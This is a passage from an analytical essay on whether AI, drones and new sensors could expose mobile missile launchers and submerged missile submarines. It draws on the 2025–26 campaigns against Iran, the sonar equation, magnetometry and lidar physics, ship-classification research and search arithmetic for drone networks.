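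The first and third points are strong. The second partly supports the other side because it shows that a moderately capable army could deny the hunters one of their best sources by not transmitting. Long and Green reply that a nuclear-armed state would find this hard to copy. Orders would reach the crews slowly, couriers would need meeting places agreed in advance, and an attack on the landlines or the leadership could cut the launchers off. The state could avoid these problems by letting each crew fire on its own authority, but few governments want to do that. These drawbacks are real, but a government that feared a disarming strike within days might well accept some of them for the length of a crisis.

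Long and Green also argue that methods of hunting mobile missiles have improved since 1991. The RQ-170, the successor to the cancelled drone, flew undetected over Pakistan and Iran before one crashed in Iran in 2011. During the Iraq War, American intelligence built a system that combines intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate a caller in real time. Sensors that detect passing vehicles have become small enough to disguise as rocks. The campaigns against Iran were the first large test of this more optimistic view.

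### Iranian launchers in 2025 and 2026

Israel spent years preparing for its June 2025 attack on Iran, and smuggled strike drones into the country beforehand. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports Israel's claim that it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's prewar force. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained about 150 ballistic missiles, and later waves contained only tens. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher writing for the think tank CEPA, called Israel's campaign arguably the first air campaign to destroy mobile launchers on a large scale.

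The second war began on 28 February 2026. Soon afterwards, Hoffmann reported that the Israeli air force said it alone had destroyed more than 300 launchers. He gives three likely reasons for the success: Iran had put its missiles in large underground bunkers, American and Israeli drones could circle overhead almost unopposed and catch launchers as they came out, and the attackers probably knew the storage bases and dispersal routes before the war. He does not discuss targeting software such as the Pentagon's Maven system, so his account does not show how much AI contributed.

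The count then barely rose. On 12 March Israeli officials said that about two-thirds of the launchers were gone, up from the 60 per cent they had reported a week earlier, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Iran was saving its launchers and relying more on drones. The first week's strikes had probably also hit the easiest targets.

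By early April, American intelligence estimated that about half of Iran's missile launchers were intact, while Israeli officials put the operational share at 20 to 25 per cent. *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, attributes much of the gap to launchers underground. A bomb that collapses a tunnel entrance may leave the launcher inside undamaged but unable to get out. Israel left these launchers out of its count of survivors, and the American figure may have included them.

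When a ceasefire took hold on 7–8 April, officials already expected Iran to repair or dig out many of the launchers, according to Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. A month later, *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran Can Outlast Trump's Hormuz Blockade for Months* (Strobel, Hudson and Nakashima 2026, Washington Post, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer) reported that Iran had about 75 per cent of its prewar mobile launchers, citing an unnamed American official. The article also describes a confidential CIA analysis, but attributes to it only the less specific finding that Iran's missile and launcher forces were still formidable.

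A New York Times investigation soon gave a similar figure, about 70 per cent, and explained how so many launchers had survived. American commanders were short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to save some for a possible war with China or North Korea, so they sealed many tunnel entrances instead of destroying what was inside. By May Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites, according to *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the Times report.

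Not everyone accepts these figures. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), whose authors favour further strikes, estimates that Iran lost about half its launchers, but concedes that it is unknown how many of those were destroyed, damaged or inaccessible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American side of the campaign, told the Senate that the press reports were "not accurate" but gave no number of his own.

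| Estimate, 2026 | Launchers, as a share of the prewar force | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, early March | 60% lost | Destroyed or disabled |
| Israel, early April | 20–25% left | Usable at once; leaves out buried launchers |
| US intelligence, early April | About 50% left | Intact; may include buried launchers |
| US official, early May | About 75% left | Inventory after a month of ceasefire |
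| FDD, late May | About 50% lost | Destroyed, damaged or inaccessible |

Estimates of Iran's launcher losses depend heavily on what counts as a loss, as some rough arithmetic shows. Israel estimated the prewar force at 470 launchers, according to QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still intact*. If 20 to 25 per cent were usable in early April, about 350 to 375 were out of action. If Iran had 75 per cent in May, only about 120 were still missing. The other 230 to 260 or so had been buried or repairable, or had never been hit. The two governments may have started from different prewar totals, which would change the result. But if Iran kept three-quarters of a force of 470, Israel cannot have wrecked more than 300 launchers beyond repair.

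Missiles were no easier to count. Around the start of April, Israeli ministers heard that Iran had 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*, while an Israeli air force official cited by FDD put the number able to reach Israel at just over 1,000. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that in November American intelligence still had low confidence in its estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Damage assessment, the last step of the kill chain, remained unreliable even after weeks of nearly unopposed surveillance.

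The Israeli way of counting made sense for the people under fire in March, because a launcher behind a collapsed entrance could not shoot at them. By 19 March the Pentagon was reporting a 90 per cent fall in ballistic missile attacks on American forces. The American way is better for assessing nuclear deterrence, because a state can dig out a launcher and retaliate weeks later. A nuclear attacker, though, would have less reason to stop at sealing the entrance.

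### Would the same conditions hold against Russia or China?

The successful hunts had some combination of noisy targets, helpful geography, control of the air, long preparation and careless opponents.

Noise would still help an attacker find China's missile submarines. CSIS describes the current Chinese model, the Type 094, as two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian missile submarines. Russia's boats are harder to hear, and new technology may not change this soon. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds no meaningful near-term threat to the missile submarines that can already hide.

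Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, argues that geography partly decides how well a nuclear submarine can hide. Russian and Chinese boats leave from ports close to American allies, so a hunter could pick them up on the way out, as in the Cold War. According to CSIS, even China's newest submarine-launched missile cannot reach most of the American homeland from protected waters, a problem early Soviet missile submarines also had. However, Stefanick points out that both countries can defend their bastions with attack submarines, ships, aircraft and shore-based air defences. The United States also had only 50 attack submarines to hunt with in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and in a war with China it would need them for many other jobs.

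Air superiority is the condition least likely to carry over to a war with China or Russia. The United States and Israel destroyed as much as 80 per cent of Iran's air defences, and even then some airspace stayed dangerous. CSIS does not think the United States could count on controlling the air in a war with China, and Russia's size and defences would make it similarly difficult there. Long and Green suggested that a stealthy drone might enter western China from Afghanistan through northern Pakistan, but American forces left Afghanistan in 2021.

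Preparation would carry over better. American intelligence has had decades to study Russian and Chinese bases, patrol routes and communications, just as Israel studied Iran's. This knowledge is most useful while forces keep to their peacetime habits, with most launchers in garrison and most submarines in port. It loses value quickly once a crisis begins and the launchers disperse. Iran appears to have changed its tactics within two weeks while under constant attack, and Russia or China might have days or weeks of warning before the first shot.

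A disarming strike would also have to achieve a much higher success rate, much sooner. The 2026 campaign lasted nearly 40 days, and Hoffmann estimates that Iran launched 600 to 700 ballistic missiles in the first six. In 2025 Israel chose when to attack after years of preparation, and Iran still fired about 150 missiles in its first two waves. Israel could endure this because the warheads were conventional and its defences stopped many of them. A nuclear attacker could do better than these figures suggest by crushing tunnels and bombarding whole areas, which was not attempted in either campaign. But it could not rely on the method that worked so well over Iran, where drones waited above the bunkers for launchers to come out, because a nuclear launcher that came out after the first strike might fire before anyone could hit it.

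## What can sensors and machine learning detect of a submerged submarine?

The drones that waited above Iran's bunkers would be of little use against a submarine at depth, because cameras and radar hardly work through seawater. Seawater conducts electricity, so a radar wave drives small currents in it and loses its energy within centimetres. Blue-green light travels further, but the water absorbs and scatters nearly all of it within about 100 metres. Sound can travel for tens or hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes thousands, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, a study of how warming seas affect submarine hunting.

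Low-frequency sound travels farthest underwater because seawater absorbs so little of its energy. Over one kilometre, a 100-hertz tone loses less than a thousandth of its energy to absorption, while a 10,000-hertz tone loses about a quarter. Sonar crews listen for the steady, low-frequency tones of a submarine's machinery, and for the noise across a wider range of frequencies that comes from its propeller and the water rushing past its hull.

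### The passive sonar equation

Passive sonar listens without transmitting anything. It detects a submarine when

SL − TL − NL + AG ≥ DT

- SL, the source level, is the loudness of the submarine as it would be one metre away.
- TL, the transmission loss, is the amount by which the sound weakens on its way to the listener.
- NL, the noise level, is the background from waves, rain, animals and shipping in the same band of frequencies.
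- AG, the array gain, is the benefit of combining many hydrophones, which lets the listener favour sound from one direction.
- DT, the detection threshold, is the ratio of signal to noise that the processor needs before it can report a submarine without too many misses or false alarms.

All five are in decibels. Adding 10 decibels multiplies a sound's power by ten, and adding 6 roughly quadruples it.

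As an invented example, suppose a submarine has a source level of 110 decibels, the noise is 70, the array gain is 20 and the detection threshold is zero. The sound can then lose 110 − 70 + 20 − 0 = 60 decibels and still be detectable. If it spreads evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss is 20 log₁₀ r, where r is the distance in metres. The loss reaches 60 decibels at 1,000 metres, so the hunter can hear the submarine from up to 1 kilometre away.

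If better processing lowers the detection threshold by 6 decibels, the range doubles to about 2 kilometres. Making the submarine 6 decibels quieter would then return the range to 1 kilometre.

In real oceans, the surface, the seabed and layers of different temperature can trap sound, so that beyond some distance it spreads more like a widening cylinder and loses only 10 log₁₀ r. In those conditions 6 decibels would quadruple the range. Elsewhere, detection can be much harder. Stefanick cites measurements near Hainan, where China bases submarines, in which a small change of direction altered the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Noise in the deep South China Sea can vary a hundredfold, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. In the invented example, 20 decibels of extra noise would cut the range from 1 kilometre to 100 metres.

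The best public estimates of real detection ranges may come from Chinese naval researchers. In 2021 they calculated how far away American systems could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap between Japanese islands that leads to the Pacific. The table combines their broadband and narrowband results, as Stefanick reports them.

| American system | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
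|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

A missile submarine on patrol has little reason to travel fast, so the column for slow submarines matters more. The ranges should be shorter for American missile submarines, which are quieter than Chinese ones. All the ranges are modeled, not measured, and the range for a single kind of array can vary more than tenfold, so quoting one detection range for "modern sonar" is misleading.

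Climate change may shift these figures too. *Climate Change and Military Power* compares simulated transmission loss for 1970–1999 and 2070–2099. In the later period, detection is significantly harder in the middle latitudes of the North Atlantic and moderately harder in the Greenland Sea, the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea, but changes little near Tenerife or in the South China Sea. The simulations cover only temperature and salinity, and future noise levels could strengthen or offset the effect.

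A hunter can change only some of the terms. Moving closer reduces the transmission loss, but requires some idea of where the submarine is. A longer array increases the gain, but the benefit is limited because the sea distorts sound differently along the array's length. Listening for longer lowers the threshold, but a simple detector that adds up sound energy must listen about sixteen times as long to lower it by 6 decibels, and the submarine may have moved on by then.

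Software can improve only the array gain and the detection threshold, and only up to a limit. If the statistics of the signal and the noise are known exactly, there is a best possible test for telling them apart, and no neural network can beat it. In practice nobody knows the statistics exactly, because ocean noise keeps changing. Machine learning can help to the extent that existing processors fall short of the limit. How far short they fall is crucial to this debate, but it isn't public. Stefanick doubts that better processing can fully make up for quieter submarines.

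### Active sonar

As submarines have become quieter, navies have relied more on active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so quiet machinery is no defence against it. The sound has to travel to the submarine and back, so under spherical spreading, doubling the range weakens the echo by 12 decibels, compared with 6 for the one-way sound that passive sonar detects. The submarine can also reduce the echo with a coating that absorbs sound, or by transmitting sound that partly cancels it.

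The main drawback of active sonar is that its pulse reveals the transmitter. The pulse reaches the submarine after a one-way trip, while the hunter needs the much fainter echo, so the submarine can usually hear the sonar and turn away well before the sonar can detect it. A louder pulse also produces louder unwanted echoes from the seabed, the surface and fish, so extra power eventually stops helping. Stefanick gives ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometres for one 10-kilohertz sonar in the Yellow Sea, depending on the season and the sonar's depth, though longer ranges are possible.

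Multistatic sonar puts the transmitters and receivers in different places. The receivers are silent, so a submarine's crew may know where a pulse came from but not where the receivers are. The crew therefore can't tell which way to point the submarine's narrow bow to make it harder to detect. Aircraft can drop the transmitters and receivers as buoys, and navies can fix them to the seabed or mount them on underwater drones.

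The transmitters still reveal their own positions, which matters much more to an intruder than to a defender. A state protecting its own bastion can transmit freely and repair its equipment from shore, but an American submarine that transmitted in the Barents Sea would reveal its presence to the Russian navy. This is one reason Stefanick thinks new technology will favour the submarines' defenders. The reasoning works well for Russia and China, but the risk of exposing transmitters wouldn't stop a navy from using multistatic sonar in the open ocean, where the obstacle is the size of the area it would have to cover.

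### Magnetic detection and quantum sensors

Some researchers expect other physical effects to reveal submarines. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, argues in Asia Times that by the 2030s radar satellites, quantum magnetometers, fibre-optic cables and AI could make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies in the twentieth century, though he admits that this is technically ambitious. These sensors rely on quite different physics.

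A magnetometer measures magnetic fields, and a submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's field around it. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT undergraduate thesis, modelled this distortion for the Columbia class, the next American missile submarine. At a distance the hull behaves like a bar magnet whose field weakens with the cube of the distance. The greatest possible detection range is roughly

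r = (μ₀m / 2πB)^(1/3)

where m is the magnetic strength of the hull, B is the weakest field the instrument can detect and μ₀ is a physical constant. Because of the cube root, an instrument ten times as sensitive can detect the submarine from only about 2.15 times as far away. A thousandfold gain in sensitivity buys at most a tenfold gain in range.

Quantum magnetometers use effects such as the spin of atoms to measure very weak magnetic fields. The detector that the US Navy is getting for its submarine-hunting helicopters already uses the spin of helium atoms, although quantum magnetometers are often described as an emerging technology. The detector's manufacturer claims a range of 1,200 metres. Hospitals use superconducting sensors that can pick up the far weaker fields of the human brain, and Coy calculates that a sensor that sensitive could in principle detect a submarine from about 10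 kilometres.

That figure is an upper limit because it ignores magnetic noise from the surroundings. In an airborne test of a superconducting sensor against a surface ship, the noise left after processing was still about a hundred times larger than the brain signals. Putting that noise level into Coy's formula gives a range of only 2 to 3 kilometres. A more sensitive instrument would measure the noise more precisely but would not make the submarine easier to distinguish from it.

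Stupples writes that quantum magnetometers could in theory detect a steel hull from tens of kilometres away. But a hull's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so extending the range from 1.2 to 30 kilometres would require both sensitivity and noise to improve more than 15,000-fold. Submarine builders could also respond by demagnetising hulls more often, fitting coils that cancel the field, or building hulls from titanium, as the Soviet Union did for some submarines. The case against long-range magnetic detection is strong, and it depends more on the cube law than on guesses about future instruments.

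A submarine's electric field and gravitational pull offer no clear advantage over its magnetic field for detection. The electric field is weak, and studies suggest it is distinguishable from natural noise only within tens of metres. A gravity sensor would have to distinguish the submarine from a ridge of sand.

### Wakes, lasers and cables

A moving submarine leaves a turbulent wake and can set off internal waves, which are slow undulations between layers of water. If the wake or waves reach the surface, they slightly change its roughness. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from a moving satellite or aircraft, can sometimes detect this change without having to penetrate the water.

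The United States and the Soviet Union both studied this intensively from the 1970s. The effect is real, but strongest when a submarine moves fast and shallow. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection "decreases dramatically" when the submarine is slow or deep, when the wind is strong, or when the radar is far away relative to its speed, as it is on a satellite. Missile submarines can patrol slowly and deep, but attack submarines hunting in shallow coastal water often can't, so this method might work better for a defender's radar aircraft than for a satellite searching for American missile submarines. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar satellites can reliably search for missile submarines in the open ocean.

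Lidar can search below the surface directly by measuring the reflections of laser pulses. Concern about it grew after Chinese scientists described a planned ocean-science satellite mission, Guanlan, as a step towards a "transparent ocean". Stefanick estimates what hunting submarines this way would require. A satellite in low orbit passes over the sea at about 7,000 metres a second, so to land three pulses on a submarine 10 metres wide, it would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second. Each pulse needs about 1 joule for enough light to return, so the laser would need an output of about 2 kilowatts, compared with around 10 kilowatts for the least powerful laser weapons. Eye safety also limits the energy of each pulse, because a 5-joule pulse is close to being unsafe for human eyes.

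Even this laser would cover only a narrow line below the satellite. It would also be blocked by clouds, which cover between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season. Any other object about 10 metres across could cause a false contact. A submarine could largely avoid detection by staying below the depth that the light reaches.

Using fibre-optic cables as sensors may be the most interesting of these proposals, because thousands of kilometres of cable already lie on the seabed. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument at one end sends laser pulses down the fibre and measures the faint light that tiny flaws scatter back. A passing sound wave slightly stretches the glass, which alters the returning light, and the light's delay shows where along the cable this happened. Each section of the cable therefore works like a hydrophone. Stupples suggests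 that a single transoceanic cable could in principle detect a submarine crossing an ocean basin.

But a cable that listens is still passive sonar. The submarine is no louder, and its sound weakens just as much with distance. The advantage of a cable is that it puts many listening points in the water, and one of them may be close to the submarine. Stupples gives no detection range for a submarine and mentions no trial against one. Until somebody publishes those, cables are a plausible way to add listening points along known routes, which would help a hunter but fall far short of making submarines easy to find throughout the ocean.

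### What machine learning has achieved

Most public research on machine learning and sonar is about recognition, or deciding what kind of vessel made a sound. The recordings come mainly from Ocean Networks Canada, an observatory with hydrophones on the seabed off British Columbia. Researchers identify the ship in a recording by matching the sound to the radio signals ships use to broadcast their identity and position.

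Collections of ship recordings have grown quickly. ShipsEar, from 2016, has about 3 hours of recordings, and DeepShip, from 2021, has 47. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *ONCship*, assembled 4,521 hours. They trained a model on most of these recordings and a large collection of everyday sounds. The model then identified the type of ship in DeepShip recordings with 62 per cent accuracy. DeepShip has only four types: cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs.

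Earlier papers often reported much higher scores, but some were misleading. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) showed in *UniqueShip* that researchers had often put recordings of the same ship in both the training and test data. A model could then score well by recognizing individual ships instead of learning what a tanker sounds like. Hashemi's team retested one model with no ship in both sets.

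| Dataset | Accuracy with the same ships in training and test | Accuracy with the ships kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShip, four ship types | 71% | 59% |
| VTUAD, four ship types and background | 89% | 42% |
| UniqueShip, four ship types and background | 83% | 66.5% |

Other researchers may not be able to check for this. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026) notes that the processed version of ShipsEar doesn't record which clips came from the same recording.

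Hashemi and colleagues also tested what kind of data helps most. Doubling the number of different ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by only about 1. If accuracy kept rising at the same rate as ships were added, getting from 66.5 to 80 per cent would take roughly forty times as many ships. This would make it hard to train a model on missile submarines, since the United States has only 14.

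Memorising individual vessels could be useful, though, to a hunter who has a good recording of a particular submarine and wants to recognise it again. Cao and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise known ships on separate occasions. Its first guess was right about 53 per cent of the time, and the right ship was among its first five guesses nearly 69 per cent of the time. A navy that had already recorded a rival's submarines leaving port might use the same approach to link later contacts to those recordings.

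Public ship recordings are a poor substitute for recordings of quiet missile submarines. Merchant ships are much louder and are not designed to avoid detection. UniqueShip's ship recordings all come from vessels within 2 kilometres of the hydrophone, and its background recordings come from times when no ship was within 8 kilometres. The dataset therefore leaves out ships between 2 and 8 kilometres away, whose sounds are faint but present, as a quiet submarine's would be.

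*When Big Data Becomes a Curse* (2026) warns that a model can learn the peculiarities of a hydrophone or station instead of the sounds that matter, and then fail elsewhere. *UA-Bench* (2026) notes that a real recording mixes a ship's sound with the effects of the water it travelled through, so researchers can't easily tell how the same ship would sound in another sea. A submarine's owner can choose where it patrols, and a foreign navy may have few recordings from there.

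Researchers have started to work on detection as well as recognition. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) connects a language model to a processor that uses several hydrophones, the direction of the sound and information about the surroundings. The system decides whether a target is present and, if so, describes it. The targets were simulated, and the system has not yet been tested on recordings from the sea. Data are even scarcer for active sonar. *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025) reports a lack of open datasets, and its model learned from sounds in air before training on sonar.

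Published neural networks still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, according to Stefanick, and the most successful ones combine learning with ocean physics and older signal processing methods. This published research doesn't show what navies can do with secret data. The US Navy has followed Russian and Chinese submarines for decades and presumably has far better recordings than any university. Its rivals probably have far fewer recordings of American missile submarines, so machine learning may help the United States more than it helps anyone hunting American submarines.

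### The US Navy's trial in 2026

In July 2026 the US Navy tested an AI sonar system called SensorMAX during RIMPAC, a multinational exercise near Hawaii (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). Helicopters dropped listening buoys, and SensorMAX analysed the sound and helped the crews identify targets. When the buoys picked up a new sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and sent a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted link.

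Lockheed Martin says that each round of retraining takes less than five minutes and that a crew can monitor eight buoys at once, twice as many as before. Monitoring more buoys would let a crew search a larger area, and fast retraining could help when a submarine sounds different from the recordings on file. But these figures come from the system's manufacturer, and Peck's article gives no detection range, false-alarm rate or description of the submarines involved. The trial is therefore evidence that AI can make sonar crews more productive, but not that it can help them hear quieter submarines.

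### Sanchez's assessment

Eli Sanchez of MIT published the most recent broad study of these technologies in *International Security* in the summer of 2026. Sanchez concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve the detection of missile submarines, and that the improvement is "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Sanchez explains the reasons for the conclusion about each technology in a talk at MIT, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*.

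Quantum sensors fail because they don't address what currently limits detection. This fits Coy's finding that background noise can drown out a submarine's magnetic field however good the instrument is. Sanchez makes the same objection to advanced acoustic sensors. Good hydrophones can already detect the sea's background noise, so a more sensitive one would mostly pick up that noise more clearly.

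Satellite sensors and lidar could help in principle, but they would need technical advances far beyond what Sanchez considers plausible in the foreseeable future. This objection is weaker than the one to quantum sensors because it depends on a forecast of engineering progress. Stefanick's lidar calculation supports the objection for now, though putting a 2-kilowatt laser in orbit is physically possible, if expensive and difficult, and clouds and depth are harder problems to overcome.

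AI does better because it works on sound, the signal that carries furthest underwater, and because existing processors may be missing some of the information in it. Sanchez judges that the algorithms in the unclassified literature offer incremental gains. That is a fair reading of the published work, but it can't rule out a secret system that performs much better. Sanchez also thinks it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. This forecast is less well supported than the finding about present technology, because few people can say what AI research will produce over decades.

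The sonar equation gives a rough idea of how good a secret system would have to be. In the invented example, the hunter could hear the submarine from 1 kilometre. Hearing it from 50 kilometres would mean picking out a signal 34 decibels weaker (about 2,500 times) if the sound spread spherically, or 17 decibels weaker (50 times) if it spread cylindrically after the first kilometre. With a software breakthrough, most of that improvement would have to come from data that navies have been studying for seventy years, and the submarine's owner could offset some of it with quieter machinery.

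## Could drones and seabed networks make the oceans transparent?

The oceans would be transparent if a hunter could reliably locate submerged submarines across the waters where they patrol. That depends on how many sensors the hunter can put in the water and where, as well as on how good each one is. A sensor that can detect a submarine from 1 kilometre away is useless if the submarine never comes that close.

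### Covering an ocean

Suppose a missile submarine could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, an area about the size of Canada. Stefanick estimates that American submarines have even more room, tens of millions of square kilometres. A fixed sensor with a detection radius of 1 kilometre covers 3.14 square kilometres, so covering the 10 million would take about 3.2 million sensors. With a radius of 10 kilometres, it would take about 32,000. The sensors' circles would have to overlap to avoid gaps, which would raise both figures by about a fifth.

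The number of sensors needed to cover an area falls with the square of their detection range, so a modest gain in sonar helps a network more than a single ship. Under spherical spreading, a 6-decibel improvement doubles a sonar's range, which would cut the number of sensors to a quarter. Making the submarine 6 decibels quieter would return the number to its original level.

More sensors also produce more false alarms. If each of 32,000 sensors mistook something else for a submarine once a week, the operators would have to check more than 4,500 false contacts a day to find perhaps a dozen real submarines. Stefanick notes that the software that joins contacts into tracks can fail once false alarms become too dense, even with unlimited computing power.

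### Searching with moving sensors

Drones, ships and aircraft can search the ocean instead of filling it. If they search at random, the chance of having detected a particular submarine at least once is

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

- W is the sweep width, or twice the detection range.
- v is the searcher's speed.
- t is the time spent searching.
- A is the area that might contain the submarine.

Wvt is the area the searcher has swept. When it equals A, the chance of detection is only 63 per cent, because the submarine may have moved into water the searcher has already covered. Reaching 95 per cent takes three times as much searching.

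Stefanick works through an example that favours the hunters. Ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres. The hunters already know which fifth of the area each target is in, so two of them can search each fifth. They travel at 10 kilometres an hour, detect everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms and meet no opposition. After 60 days, the chance that they have found a given target is about 62 per cent, but the chance that they have found all five is about 10 per cent. After 180 days, the chances are about 95 and 77 per cent.

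Even then, "found" means only that a hunter detected the submarine at some point in those six months, which falls far short of custody. In a different example, 1,000 drones are spread over 10 million square kilometres, each moving at 5 kilometres an hour and able to detect a submarine from 1 kilometre away. In a month they sweep 7.2 million square kilometres, which gives them about a 51 per cent chance of detecting a given submarine at least once. But at any moment they cover only about 3,100 square kilometres, so the chance that the submarine is within range of a drone is about 0.03 per cent. If a drone detected the submarine and then lost it, a day later a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 240 kilometres, an area of about 180,000 square kilometres. A roughly even chance of one contact a month would therefore be almost useless to a state planning a disarming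 strike.

Long-range arrays have a similar weakness. According to Finabel (2026), a centre for cooperation between European armies, SOSUS at its peak could place a submarine only within a radius of about 97 kilometres, an area of nearly 30,000 square kilometres, or about the size of Belgium.

### Following a submarine with drones

To track a submarine continuously after it is detected, a drone has to keep up with it quietly and hand over to another drone before running out of energy. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, compares three designs for large drones.

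| Drone | Length | Speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's largest designs | 40 m | 37 km/h (claimed) | 18,500 km |
| Orca (United States) | 26 m | 15 km/h | 12,000 km |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 12 m | 13 km/h | 1,600 km |

A drone is unlikely to reach its full range at its top speed, because going faster uses much more energy per kilometre. Stefanick cites a Chinese calculation that an American drone with a better power source could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, or about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3. Halving the speed raises its endurance from about 30 hours to about 12 days. Following a British missile submarine through a patrol of 150 to 200 days would take at least a dozen such drones in succession, not counting their journeys out and back.

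Diesel engines give the largest drones more endurance but are noisy. A small nuclear reactor could run for months, but Stefanick thinks a reactor-powered drone quiet enough to follow a submarine would cost nearly as much as a crewed attack submarine.

Handing the pursuit from one drone to another is also difficult, because no one can predict where the submarine will go and a replacement has to be within reach wherever the first drone runs low on energy. Stefanick assumes that one drone could signal to another underwater over 10 kilometres at most, and that the submarine might detect the signal. Drones would then have to wait at 10-kilometre intervals across the whole patrol area, so covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them. Many more would be in transit or under repair.

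This may be too pessimistic. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that a drone could surface to report, or pass its data to an underwater station. If that let the waiting drones sit 100 kilometres apart, 1,000 would be enough, which would be expensive but not impossible. However, a drone that surfaces may lose the submarine. Its replacement, travelling at 10 kilometres an hour, might also need up to seven hours to arrive, and by then the submarine would be somewhere else.

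Operating far from home makes all these problems worse. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, quoted in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), points out that just crossing the Atlantic or Pacific takes up much of a drone's space, energy and computing power.

Adversaries can also sabotage the equipment. In 2021 a Norwegian undersea surveillance network suffered an unexplained break in its cables, and Stefanick says Russia has developed specialised means of disrupting such systems. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have captured two American underwater drones in the Strait of Hormuz in September 2026. A state could wait until a crisis to cut a network's cables, so that the hunter lost the information when it needed it.

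### What governments are building

China's Transparent Ocean programme is the most ambitious attempt at an undersea surveillance network. Horowitz describes five layers:

- seabed observatories and listening arrays, joined by cable
- buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile network or sound
- surveillance from ships and aircraft
- satellites that observe the ocean
- AI software to combine the data, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain"

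According to Asia Times, China's system is meant to make the Western Pacific transparent to submarine activity. Horowitz says the system is still in development, from the sensors to the software, and judges that China wants to challenge American undersea power this way but cannot yet do so.

In 2017 Chinese state media announced that China would spend more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, over five years on a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Stefanick estimates that Chinese missile submarines use about 3 million square kilometres of nearby sea. Covering that area would take about 9,500 sensors, each covering a 10-kilometre radius, so the budget would allow roughly $31,000 per sensor, including cables and installation. The network probably concentrates on straits, bases and other selected places.

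China also has at least five extra-large drone models in service or development, according to Sullivan (2026), who says China intends them partly to weaken American undersea surveillance. Two appeared in a Beijing parade in September 2025, and that autumn China was testing two even larger designs in the South China Sea. Jones warns that outsiders have no real way to know whether the drones on display are operational or meant to mislead.

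On 10 November 2026 the British government announced Atlantic Net, a £90 million agreement with the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity. *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables* (Schuler, 2026) describes it as the first operational phase of Atlantic Bastion, a wider Royal Navy programme to combine crewed ships and submarines with autonomous systems. Atlantic Net will use underwater sensors, drones and AI analysis to detect and track Russian submarines in the North Atlantic, and the government expects it to start operating in 2027. It is meant to give warships and attack submarines earlier warning, so crewed vessels would presumably still do much of the trailing.

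The United States has struggled to field large underwater drones. Boeing's Orca, intended for jobs including surveillance, minelaying and anti-submarine work, is about five years behind schedule, according to a July 2026 Government Accountability Office report that O'Connor cites. Another design, Manta Ray, is about a decade from operational use. In March 2026 Anduril announced that the Pentagon had chosen it to build another extra-large drone. Jones says the United States currently has no major operational programme for large underwater drones, though this could change quickly. He says the country has repeatedly stopped and restarted its efforts, so the delays reflect policy as well as difficult engineering.

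### The Chinese 5 per cent study

In August 2025 engineers led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a study of an AI system for hunting submarines. The study attracted attention abroad because it put a submarine's chance of escape at only 5 per cent. Chen reports in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* that the system combines data from sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, underwater sensors, radar, and measurements of the sea's temperature and saltiness, and turns the results into simple instructions for the crew.

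The figure comes from computer simulations in which the system located its target about 95 per cent of the time, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025). This result means little without the conditions behind it, because under the random-search formula any sensor reaches 95 per cent if the total area it sweeps is three times the size of the search area. Stefanick's attack submarines reach the same figure after six months. DW's account omits the size of the search area, the loudness of the simulated submarine and the number of buoys the helicopters dropped. Helicopters can stay out for only a few hours, so the system would be most useful once something else had revealed the submarine's rough position.

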